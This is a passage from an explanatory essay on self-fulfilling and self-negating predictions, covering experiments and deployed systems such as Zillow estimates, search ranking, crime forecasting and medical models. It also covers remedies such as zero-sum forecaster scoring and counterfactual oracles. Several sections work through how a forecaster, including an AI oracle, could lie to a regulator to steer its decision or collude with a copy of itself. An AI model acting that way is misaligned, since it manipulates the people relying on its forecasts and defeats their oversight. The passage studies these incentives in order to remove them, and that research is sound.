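People responded strongly, but in a way that made them less predictable. A predictor that always guessed "both boxes" would have been right about 85% of the time with the random generator, but only about 56% of the time with the AI. Naito and Shirado describe people as narrowing the futures they consider, which may be true of an individual's reasoning, but the group's choices became more varied.

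The evidence on why people responded is mixed. In the second study, participants thought on average that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62–63% of the time, which is above chance but below the two thirds at which taking only box B starts to make sense. People who took one box and people who took both held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how far they treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted, but they inferred this from a model of the choices and did not measure it directly.

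Several participants who took only box B said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict, which doesn't fit that account. If they guessed its prediction correctly, box B was empty and they earned nothing. A predictor would have little to gain from telling people that it is predicting their choices if they react this way.

The response isn't specific to AI either, since the human expert had a larger effect than the AI in the imagined situations.

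### Five rounds with a fixed prediction

The fourth study tested whether the predictions became more accurate over time. Its 201 participants made the choice five times and learned the AI's prediction and their payoff after each round. The AI always predicted box B alone for 100 of them and both boxes for the other 101. Across the two groups, its accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the AI's predictions stayed fixed while people's choices came to match them more often.

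The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. The share of this group taking only box B fell to 30.6%, so the AI was right 69.4% of the time in the last round. In the other group, the share taking only box B stayed flat, and the overall figure implies that the AI was right about 49% of the time.

A simpler explanation for this pattern is that people kept to choices that paid and dropped those that didn't. If the AI always predicts both boxes, box B is always empty, so anyone who takes it alone gets nothing and has an obvious reason to try something else. If the AI always predicts box B alone, that box is always full, so anyone who takes it alone gets $3 every time. Taking both boxes would pay $4, but no bad result prompts them to change. People could behave this way without giving the AI any authority over their choices.

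The prediction still had a causal effect, since the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. But it may have worked only by determining how much money was in the box, much as a bank can raise a borrower's risk of default by charging more interest. To test this, researchers could give another group the same sequence of empty or full boxes and say only that someone had set their contents in advance. If those people changed their choices at the same rate, the supposed prediction would have had no effect beyond determining the money in the box. Naito and Shirado left out a random-generator group because a generator that always gave the same result would have required deception. Researchers could avoid that problem by truthfully saying that the boxes followed a fixed plan.

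They also point out that 30.6% is still well above the 15.3% who took only box B with the random generator, and infer that the AI's influence persists after repeated failure. However, the 15.3% comes from a different study in which people chose only once, and the 30.6% might have fallen further after the fifth round.

On average, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at 57.6%. Their estimates showed no overall trend, but the reported regression has them rising by about one percentage point a round in the group where the AI always predicted both boxes, and falling by about 1.3 points a round in the other group. People apparently noticed how well the AI was doing, and those who saw its accuracy improve gave it some credit for a change in their own behaviour.

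### If accuracy had decided which predictor survived

None of these experiments gave a predictor a chance to learn from people's reactions. The researchers altered the ratings, drew the election forecasts at random and wrote the AI's predictions into a script. The experiments can show that people respond to predictions, but not that a predictor would learn to exploit the response.

The fourth study does make it possible to calculate which prediction selection would have favoured. Suppose an operator had tried both of the AI's fixed predictions and kept the more accurate one. After the first round, the two groups' choices did not differ significantly, so the operator would have had little basis for choosing between the predictions. After the fifth, the operator would have seen about 69% accuracy from always predicting both boxes and 49% from always predicting box B alone. About 90 people in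 each group are enough to detect a difference of that size reliably, whereas the language-model test in the previous section would need thousands of outcomes.

The operator would have kept the predictor that was worse for participants. In the last round, people earned an average of about $0.69 when the AI always predicted both boxes and about $3.51 when it always predicted box B alone. Ordinary retraining might have led to the same choice without any reward for steering, because slightly more than half of the people in the box B group took both boxes in the last round. A model that predicted the majority's choice would have switched to predicting both boxes, and box B would have been empty from then on.

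## Evidence from systems in use

The operator of a real system, unlike a researcher running an experiment, usually publishes the model's best forecast to everyone and sees only what happens next. If accuracy then rises, the model may have learned more about people who haven't changed, its predictions may have changed people's behavior in ways that made it easier to predict, or the operator may have started recording different outcomes.

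Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a lender that uses a model to choose borrowers and then has data only on the loans it approved. Suppose half of all applicants have a 10% chance of defaulting and the other half have a 40% chance. A model that predicts these probabilities correctly has an average squared loss of 0.165 across all applicants. If the lender approves only the safer half, the average squared loss on the approved loans is 0.09, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

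Checking whether forecasts match outcomes doesn't settle the question either. Perdomo points out that a forecaster can influence events so that the outcomes look like random draws from its own forecasts. An analyst who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the forecaster was just very good at predicting.

### Telling influence from foresight

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain why ordinary records can hide a prediction's influence. A model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the records don't show what would have happened to them under a different prediction.

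Suppose a website estimates every home at $3,000 per square metre, and homes sell for exactly that. Buyers may value space at $3,000 per square metre and ignore the website. Or the sale price may be $1,500 per square metre plus half of the estimate. Both explanations fit every sale. But if the website lowered its estimates to $2,000 per square metre, a 100-square-metre home would still sell for $300,000 under the first explanation, but for $250,000 under the second. Under the second explanation, a price model trained on the old sales would be wrong by $50,000, which is half of the change in the estimate.

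Their solution is to record every prediction and train another model that takes the prediction as an input, along with the person's features. They show that this can recover the prediction's effect in three situations:

- The predictions are partly random, so that similar people receive different ones.
- The deployed model is more complicated than the true relationship between features and outcomes. If sale prices should rise smoothly with size but the estimates have odd bumps, matching bumps in the sale prices point to the estimates' influence.
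- The predictions come in steps, such as "high risk" and "low risk", while the outcome would otherwise change smoothly. A sudden change in outcomes at the cut-off is then an effect of the label.

The method assumes that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about. It would therefore miss a recommender that drives some users away, or a credit score that leads applicants to rearrange their finances.

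Randomization is the most direct of these approaches. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing it before anyone trains a model. The operator tosses a coin to give each case a prediction of 0 or 1, then uses a standard statistical test to compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. In the simplest version, the number of cases needed in each group is about

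N = 3.84 · s(2 − s)/(2d²),

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If the outcome occurs 40% of the time after one prediction and 60% after the other, N is 48. For rates of 49% and 51%, it is 4,800. These are minimum figures. With N cases, the expected difference only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time, and catching it four times in five takes roughly twice as many cases. When the two rates were nearly equal, 10,000 cases per group weren't enough in Gower-Winter and Krempl's simulations.

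The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone the same way. If a "high risk" label raised the outcome rate by 20 points for half the population and lowered it by 20 points for the other half, the groups would look identical.

A positive result shows that predictions change outcomes, but not that they make people more predictable. Rates of 40% and 60% have the same floor on the squared loss, 0.24, so predictions that move the rate by 20 points can leave predictability unchanged. An operator can calculate the floor for each group from the same data. Like the earlier checkerboard test, this test can't show whether training selected the model for its influence.

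### How far ranking moves clicks

The best measurement of influence on a large platform comes from web search. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each new search. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 volunteers, nearly all on Google.

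The top result normally received 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when the extension swapped it with the third. Ads and shopping boxes added to the effect. For searches where a shopping box normally appears, the top result received 66% fewer clicks when moved to second place on a page with ads and boxes than in first place on a page without them.

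The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the sample doesn't represent all users. But the European Commission found an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom when it investigated Google for favouring its own shopping service.

The swap gives a lower bound of 0.19 on Google's performative power over clicks on the top result. This is a large influence, but we can't infer from it how much accuracy Google could gain by steering users. The theorem that limits this gain requires an upper bound on performative power, and we can't get one from an experiment with a few mild rearrangements.

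Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a model ranked results by their recorded clicks, the data would therefore support almost any order it had already used. However, Google's usual top result received more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did when moved there. Always guessing that the user would click the first result would therefore be right most often under Google's own order. That order makes clicks easier to predict than those alternatives do and also appears to suit users best, so learning users' preferences and steering their clicks would both lead a search engine to it.

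Changes to search ads that increase clicks can also make users harder to predict. Hardt and colleagues use earlier research which found that moving an ad from the second slot to the first increased clicks per viewing by 0.0048, or 21%, from a base of about 0.0233. This raises the lowest attainable squared loss from about 0.023 to 0.027, because a click that almost never happens is easier to predict than one that happens slightly more often. Rewarding a system for clicks would therefore favor the first slot, while rewarding it only for predictable users would favor the second.

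Neither study tested whether the ranking changed what people wanted later. To test Russell's claim about recommenders, a platform would have to keep people in the same group for weeks or months, train a new predictor on each group, and compare the predictors' losses. Measuring the diversity of what people watch wouldn't be enough, because a viewer who goes through ten channels in a fixed order is easier to predict than one who picks between two channels at random.

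### House prices that follow the estimate

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. Sellers see it before they choose an asking price, and buyers see it before they make an offer. After a home goes on the market or sells, Zillow uses the new price to update its estimates.

*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* uses data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh to measure how Zillow's home price estimates and the housing market affect each other. It uses occasions when Zillow updated its algorithm, which changed the estimates although the homes were the same. A simple correlation between estimates and sale prices would be weak evidence of an effect, because a renovated kitchen may raise both. Asking prices and sales responded significantly to the changed estimates, and Zillow then quickly updated its estimates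 for those homes and comparable ones.

For each of these effects, a change of a dollar at one stage led to a change of less than a dollar at the next. This is similar to the condition under which retraining converges, which is that outcomes move less than the forecast does. Errors therefore fade. In a hypothetical case where 60% of an error passed from the estimate to the sale price, and 60% of that passed back into later estimates, an error of $10,000 would shrink to $3,600 after one cycle and to about $1,300 after two. The study found the same pattern in real prices, where the disturbance from the declaration of a national emergency in March 2020 faded within a few months.

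An error in a Zestimate can still affect people who sell while it lasts. According to *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, sellers whose Zestimates are too high ask for too much. They later cut the asking price by 2% and take three days longer to sell on average, but they get more than sellers of similar homes whose Zestimates are too low.

Zestimates would make sale prices easier to predict if buyers and sellers relied on them. Suppose buyers and sellers give the estimate a weight of w and their own opinion a weight of 1 − w. If w is 0.25 and the estimate is $40,000 above what they would otherwise have agreed on, the home sells for $10,000 more and the recorded error is $30,000 instead of $40,000. The same weight reduces the variation that comes from individual opinions, so the lowest attainable squared loss falls by 44%. If w were 1,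 the estimate would match the sale price every time, whatever the home was worth. Such a predictor becomes more accurate as people trust it more, without distorting its estimates, and distortion would probably reduce that trust.

The published error rates can't show how much Zillow's estimates influence sale prices. Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024) quotes an article that compares two versions of the Zestimate. In Austin, just over 94% of homes on the market sell within 10% of the last public estimate. Zillow also keeps a hidden version that ignores the asking price, and only about 66% of homes sell within 10% of that estimate. The public version's influence could explain some of the 28-point difference, since the hidden version can't influence anyone. The asking price alone could also account for all of it, because it reflects what the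 seller knows about the home.

The study of online valuation also found that sellers with overvalued Zestimates are more likely to take their homes off the market. A home that never sells has no sale price to compare with the estimate, so the error rate may leave out some of the largest errors. As with the lender, the estimates would then look more accurate than they are.

Greater predictability may be good for people in this case. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* finds that Zestimates tend to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate*, a summary of this research, reports that an estimate that is too low may reduce the sale price, but that buyers and sellers both benefit on average because they are less uncertain about a home's value. Poorer neighbourhoods benefit more, because people there start with less information.

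These studies provide good evidence that the estimates influence prices. They don't show that Zillow rewarded or chose an algorithm for that influence.

### Recorded crime and actual crime

Some police departments use crime forecasts to decide where to patrol. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Ensign and co-authors (2018) on the feedback loops that can result. A patrol affects both how many crimes people commit and how many the police find out about.

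A hypothetical city has two districts, north and south, with ten crimes a day in each. Residents report four of the ten in each district. The city has one patrol, which finds three of the other six in whichever district it visits. Each day, a model sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime so far. If the patrol happens to start in the north, the police record seven crimes there on the first day and four in the south. The model therefore keeps sending the patrol north. After 100 days, the police have recorded 700 crimes in the north and 400 in the south, although each district has had 1,000.

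Every day, the model correctly forecasts that the north will record more crime. Before the patrol settled there, nobody could have said which district would have the higher count, so the records have become more predictable. Crime itself is no more predictable than before, because nobody in either district has changed their behaviour. An analyst who looked only at police data would wrongly conclude that the population had changed or that the model had improved.

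If patrols also deter crime, the police can even record more crime in the district that has less of it. Suppose the patrol prevents two crimes a day in the north, leaving eight. With the same rates of reporting and detection, the police record about 5.6 crimes a day there and four in the south. The patrol stays in the north because the records still make it look more dangerous, although it is now the safer district.

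A department could train the model only on crimes that residents report, of which there would be four in each district at the start. This works only if residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police. The department could also send some patrols to randomly chosen districts and correct for their presence when comparing recorded crime. Either method would reveal the loop, but not whether the department had rewarded the software for producing it. A department that judged software by how many crimes its patrols recorded would reward forecasts that send patrols where they will find crime, even if crime is no higher there than elsewhere.

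### Warnings that are meant to fail

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to give pupils in grades 6 to 9 a risk score. The system was meant to prompt schools to help high-risk pupils graduate, so its forecasts of dropout were supposed to prove wrong.

Perdomo and co-authors used the prediction-as-input method to test the system for such an effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if the system succeeds, its scores should predict who drops out, and a higher score should itself make dropping out less likely. A label with a cut-off makes this easier to test, because pupils just above and just below the cut-off are nearly the same. The jump in graduation that Farina and Perdomo mention would fit a self-negating forecast.

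The cause of such a jump would be harder to identify. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically collect data on how schools used them. Without that data, nobody can tell whether a weak effect means that the warnings don't work or that schools ignored them.

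A successful warning can make pupils either easier or harder to predict. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating from 60% to 80%, the lowest attainable squared loss falls from 0.24 to 0.16. Even the original forecast of 60%, though now 20 points too low, has a loss of only 0.20. But if help raises the chance from 30% to 50%, the lowest attainable loss rises from 0.21 to 0.25, and the original forecast's loss rises to 0.29. Rewarding the system for accuracy after deployment would therefore penalize it for helping the pupils at greatest risk. The Wisconsin system was meant to influence pupils' outcomes, whatever the size of its effect, and there is no indication that the department rewarded the model for making pupils predictable.

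### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a prediction model can appear more accurate because of the harm it causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only the patients with the better prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so the hospital doesn't treat them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

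An invented example shows the effect on accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 50 would survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
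| Survivors, fast-growing | 50 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Lowest attainable squared loss | 0.245 | 0.20 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a medical model separates patients who survive from those who die. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After deployment, 30 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.71 because the hospital has made the groups' outcomes more different.

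Comparing forecasts with outcomes does give a warning. The model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model whose forecasts match outcomes both before and after deployment can't have changed any outcomes, so it was no use for choosing treatments. A mismatch after deployment is therefore a sign that the model has had an effect, good or bad. But if a hospital responded in the usual way, by retraining the model on recent patients, the forecast would fall to 20%. The mismatch would disappear and the loss would drop from 0.245 to 0.20, but the patients would still go without treatment.

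A beneficial model can look worse after deployment. Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of another would have a heart attack, and doctors use the model to give the first group a drug that halves the risk. In groups of 100, this prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the groups' risks are now closer. The lowest attainable squared loss also falls, from 0.165 to 0.125, because heart attacks are rarer. The patients are easier to predict as measured by squared loss but harder to tell apart as measured by AUC, so a claim that a model made people more predictable has to name the measure.

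van Amsterdam and colleagues derived these results from theory and simulation, without patient data. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment. Doctors do use prognosis to limit treatment. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably won't help them. The necessary conditions for harm therefore exist, but this isn't evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

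Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving randomly chosen caregivers access to it, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This is more acceptable than randomizing the prognosis, because any forecast a patient receives is the one the model actually produced.

In the radiotherapy example, the model received no reward for withholding treatment. The hospital trained it on old records, and the harm came from the rule that the hospital attached to the model's forecasts. Monitoring could still introduce selection after training, as in the A/B test of the electricity forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that American and European regulators' plans for checking medical models after deployment focus mostly on predictive performance. If hospitals keep the models whose AUC holds up and withdraw those whose AUC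 falls, they will tend to keep the radiotherapy model and drop the heart model.

This is a plausible way for accuracy to reward steering, but still a hypothesis. None of the evidence on search, housing, policing, schools or medicine shows a deployed system that learned to make people easier to predict, or one that an operator kept because it did so. Testing the hypothesis in hospitals would require a record of every model they tried, including those they withdrew, with each model's accuracy after deployment, its effect on patients and the hospital's reason for keeping or withdrawing it.

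## Ways to remove the incentive and what they cost

If a newspaper scores its bank-run forecaster by squared error, the forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain, even though a run then follows only 94.6% of the time. The newspaper wants an accurate forecast, and presumably it also wants the bank to survive. An accurate forecast may not protect the bank, because forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make a run exactly as likely as predicted. Most of the proposed remedies make the forecast accurate but don't ensure that it is the one that best protects the bank.

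### Asking what would follow from each action

A regulator could instead ask for conditional forecasts of how likely a run is if it lends the bank money and if it doesn't. A correct answer always exists if the forecasts affect the outcome only by influencing whether the regulator lends.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that if we know only which things can influence which, this condition is the only one under which a correct forecast is certain to exist. In their example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing and therefore few cases, while a forecast of few cases leads to many, so no forecast of the case count alone can be right. A conditional forecast, of many cases without distancing and few with it, is correct whatever the government does.

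The newspaper's forecast doesn't meet the condition, because depositors read it and react to it directly. Making the forecast conditional on withdrawals wouldn't help, since the withdrawals are the run. Conditional forecasts therefore suit a regulator who takes advice in private better than a newspaper that publishes. Boeken and colleagues concede that the condition may be hard to justify in practice. They also mention researchers who forecast Covid-19 in Germany and Poland only over periods too short for new policies to change the numbers much. Shortening the period would help little with a bank run, which can start within hours of a bad headline.

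Even if it reports in private, the forecaster can gain by steering the regulator's choice of action. Suppose a run has a 30% chance if the regulator lends and a 90% chance if it doesn't. With honest forecasts, the regulator lends and the forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.21. If the forecaster falsely claims that a run is 95% likely with a loan, the regulator doesn't lend, which triples the chance of a run and reduces the forecaster's expected loss to 0.09.

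At least the forecast for the option that the regulator took was true. But Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring can't guarantee even that, because a slightly false forecast of an easy event can score better than a true forecast of a hard one. One of their examples uses the same two options, which succeed half the time and a quarter of the time, with a different decision rule. The decision-maker takes the second, more predictable option only if the forecast is at most 40% for the first and at least 40% for the second. A forecaster who says 40% for both has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an honest one. If the decision-maker picks at random a third of the time, lying still has the lower expected loss, 0.22 compared with 0.24.

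No sensible regulator would follow such a rule, and the theorem doesn't show how often a real forecaster would gain by lying about the option taken. The lie about the loan is the more practical concern, because it works on any regulator who picks the option that looks safer.

Yiling Chen and co-authors found a way to remove this incentive in 2011. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being taken and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the option that was taken. If option a has probability P(a) and its forecast has expected score S(a), the forecaster's overall expected score is the sum of P(a) × S(a)/P(a) over all options. The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the S(a), so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the probabilities.

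A regulator using this method would occasionally have to refuse the loan, even knowing that refusal makes a run 90% likely. If it refused 1% of the time, it would have to multiply the score after each refusal by 100. *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that people often can't commit to taking very bad actions at random, and that they may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Very small probabilities also require enormous amounts of training data.

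When an operator can afford to randomize, retraining becomes much simpler. Boeken and colleagues prove that if every option keeps some chance of being taken, and the forecast matters only through the choice of option, one round of retraining gives a forecast that is both correct and stable. The records for each option describe the same chances whichever forecast came before, so further retraining has nothing to chase. (The result assumes enough data and a model that can represent the truth.)

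### Penalizing only the gap

Squared loss adds the unpredictability of the outcome, R(p)(1 − R(p)), to the forecaster's error, (p − R(p))². A forecaster gains from steering because the unpredictability counts towards the score, so an obvious remedy is to penalize only the error. But calculating the error requires R(p), which is a probability, and a single outcome shows only whether the run happened.

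Two outcomes are enough. Suppose two similar banks face the same forecast p, and let y and z be 1 if the first and second bank suffer a run and 0 if they don't. Give the forecaster a penalty of

(p − y)(p − z).

If the outcomes are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, each of which is p − R(p). The expected penalty is therefore (p − R(p))², which has no term for unpredictability.

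For example, if the forecaster correctly gives each bank a 60% chance of a run, the penalty is 0.16 if both suffer one (36% likely), 0.36 if neither does (16%), and −0.24 if exactly one does (48%). The average penalty is zero because the credit the forecaster gets when the two outcomes differ offsets the penalty that ordinary scoring imposes for predicting something uncertain.

| Announced chance | Squared loss | Gap penalty, independent banks | Gap penalty, correlation 0.5 |
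|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 0.054 | 0.003 | 0.028 |

With independent banks, announcing certainty is now worse than announcing any of the three accurate forecasts. The last column shows how much this result depends on independence. Panic spreads, so a run at one bank makes a run at another more likely. A correlation of r between the outcomes adds r × R(p)(1 − R(p)) back to the expected penalty. When r is 0.5, the forecaster's best announcement is again 100%. If the outcomes always agree, the penalty is the ordinary squared loss.

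Boeken and colleagues prove the general result, that an unbiased estimate of the gap rewards correct forecasts however the forecast affects the outcome, provided a correct forecast exists. For yes-or-no outcomes, their estimator is

(f − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1),

where f is the forecast, n is the number of outcomes and m is the share in which the event happened. With several possible actions, they calculate this separately for each action, which needs at least two outcomes per action, and take a weighted average. For one action and two outcomes, it reduces to the product above. For more outcomes, it equals the average of that product over every possible pair.

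Using every pair greatly reduces the noise. If 100 independent banks each have a 60% chance of a run and the forecast is correct, splitting them into 50 separate pairs gives an average penalty with a standard deviation of 0.034. The estimator of Boeken and colleagues, which uses every pair, reduces it to 0.0034. But a forecast off by five percentage points has an expected penalty of only 0.0025, so 100 banks are still too few to detect such an error reliably.

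The estimator needs its second term. If the operator only compared the forecast with the observed share, using (f − m)², the score would still contain 1/n of the original unpredictability. With two independent banks, that is half, and the forecaster would again announce 100%. In simulations with between 2 and 46 outcomes, Boeken and colleagues confirmed that simple estimates of this kind are biased, though the bias shrinks as the number of outcomes grows.

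They also give an estimator for quantities, such as the amount of money depositors withdraw. It takes the average distance between the observed amounts and random draws from the forecast, then subtracts half the average distance between pairs of observed amounts and half the average distance between pairs of draws. If the observed amounts follow the forecast distribution, the result averages zero, however widely the amounts vary.

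All of this requires repeated outcomes under the same forecast. An operator can score forecasts for a hundred similar small banks this way, but not a forecast of next year's presidential election. The outcomes must also have the same underlying chance. If a forecast of 40% leaves one bank with a 20% chance of a run and the other with a 60% chance, the expected penalty is 0.2 × (−0.2), or −0.04. That is a lower penalty than an accurate forecast can achieve for two banks that are alike, so the forecaster has an incentive to make the banks' chances of a run differ.

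The score also doesn't favor the good fixed point, and it can make a bad one more likely. Starting from 50%, ordinary retraining lowers the bank forecast to 10%. A system that takes small steps to reduce the gap raises it to 60%, the nearest forecast with no gap, and would do the same from any starting point between 30% and about 77%. In this example, removing the reward for predictability raises the chance of a run from 10% to 60%.

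### Paying forecasters to beat each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* removes the same term with a second forecaster. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. If the world becomes more predictable, all the scores rise by the same amount, so the rewards don't change. Context swapping similarly passes the benefit of steering to a competitor.

Suppose the regulator consults two forecasters about the loan and judges each option by the more favourable of the two forecasts. If both say that a run is 95% likely after a loan, the regulator doesn't lend and both earn zero. But if one of them gave the true figure of 30%, the regulator would lend and that forecaster would beat the other by 0.65², or about 0.42. False optimism fails too. If one forecaster claims that a run is only 5% likely without a loan, the regulator may refuse to lend, but the other can give the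 true figure of 90% and win by about 0.72.

The paper proves that when both forecasters know the true chances, the regulator takes its preferred option in every equilibrium, and both forecasts for that option are honest. In an equilibrium, neither forecaster could gain by changing only its own forecasts. The scoring doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which outcomes are good, since the regulator only has to compare the forecasts it receives. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum payment guarantees this result. The paper concludes that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

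A long list of options is manageable. A regulator with 1,000 possible rescue packages could ask about two halves of the list, keep the half with the better forecast and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons. If it also randomizes among the options it considers acceptable, it can get honest forecasts for all of them. Unlike Chen and co-authors' method, this never requires choosing a disastrous option.

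A similar arrangement would work for the newspaper. One forecaster publishes p, a second sees p and submits a sealed forecast, and the newspaper pays each the other's squared loss minus their own. A second forecaster who knows how depositors react will submit R(p). The run's unpredictability adds the same amount to both expected losses, so the first forecaster's expected penalty is (p − R(p))². This is the gap penalty, but the newspaper needs only one bank and one outcome to apply it. As before, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all earn zero, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them.

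The guarantee depends heavily on both forecasters having equal information. If the rival has no information and always predicts 50%, its squared loss is always 0.25. Subtracting a constant doesn't change incentives, so the first forecaster would go back to announcing that a run is certain.

A smaller difference in knowledge can also restore the incentive to steer. In the loan example, suppose both forecasters know that a run is 30% likely after a loan. Without a loan, a run is 90% likely, but the rival thinks it is 50% likely. The regulator averages their forecasts. The better-informed forecaster can claim that a run is certain after a loan and 79% likely without one. The averages are then 65% and 64.5%, so the regulator doesn't lend, and the forecaster wins by about 0.15. If the forecaster had been honest, the regulator would have lent and the forecaster would have earned nothing. The forecaster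 steers towards whatever its rival understands least, which may not be the most predictable outcome.

Collusion is less of a problem when the payments always add up to zero, because the forecasters can't increase their combined pay. But agreeing to lie doesn't reduce their combined pay either, and the lie about the loan fails only because each forecaster could earn 0.42 by breaking the agreement. The proof assumes that each forecaster chooses its forecast while taking the other's as given. Two copies of one model might reason identically, each expecting the other to tell the same lie, and then neither would break the agreement. If the regulator averages the answers of three or more forecasters, a single honest one may be unable to change the decision. The paper's guarantee for that case requires that honest forecasters can act together.

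The paper tests the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities of the outcomes. Training accounted for how each prediction affected the decision, so it rewarded steering by design. Without a remedy, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

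Zero-sum training also helped after a model had already learned to manipulate decisions. Training the model against a slightly different version of itself removed the behaviour faster and more thoroughly than switching off the reward for steering. The paper suggests this is because the decision-maker took a wider range of actions during training. These results show that the mechanism works when the forecasters have nearly the same knowledge. The paper leaves larger differences in knowledge as an open theoretical problem.

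### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, a random device hides the answer from everyone until the event is over, and the operator scores the oracle only on those occasions. At all other times, people read the answer and the oracle receives a fixed reward. Because an answer can influence the world only when the reward is fixed, the oracle earns the most by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

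Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of a run when no forecast appears. If the oracle announces 20%, the response function gives a 15.8% chance of a run, so the forecast is off by a modest 4.2 percentage points. The oracle earns no extra reward by exaggerating its forecast or by making the bank more predictable.

The error can be much larger where people react strongly. On the hypothetical road from the first section, a counterfactual oracle would announce an 80% risk of a jam every day, because it predicts what would happen if drivers saw no forecast. That would be 48 points too high once drivers reacted to it. They would be better off with a public forecast of 50%, which would still be accurate after they reacted.

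The method also wastes data. If the device hides one answer in 100, the operator has to ask 100 questions to score one. Hiding an answer must also leave the world as it would have been without a forecast. A missing figure may alarm depositors who expect one every morning.

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a more general approach called path-specific objectives. The designer marks part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as delicate, and the system gets no credit for reward it earns by changing that part. In the bank example, the delicate part is depositors' confidence. The newspaper could score each forecast as if depositors had read a standard forecast of 50%, which leads to a run 47.6% of the time. The forecaster then does best by announcing 47.6%, because its announcement can't change the outcome used for scoring.

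Once published, that forecast produces a run 44.6% of the time, so it isn't quite accurate. If the newspaper makes each forecast the standard for the next one, it is doing ordinary retraining, and the forecast ends at 10% or 90% depending on where it starts. Depositors' confidence changes a great deal in both cases, although the forecaster earns no reward for changing it. A path-specific objective therefore removes a reason to steer people but doesn't prevent forecasts from changing them.

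The designer also has to work out what would have happened under the standard forecast, usually without having observed it. For a recommender, this means estimating what users would have clicked on if earlier recommendations hadn't changed their tastes. If the designer models this wrongly or forgets to mark something as delicate, some of the incentive comes back.

### Training a predictor that has no stake in the result

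Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a related proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledged that if several predictions would each come true if made, even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller answer. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training must be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing in it may reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning on those outcomes. It also forbids developers from choosing among saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment, so it would exclude the A/B test of the electricity forecasts. Developers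 may record later events, but only as ordinary data for a future training run.

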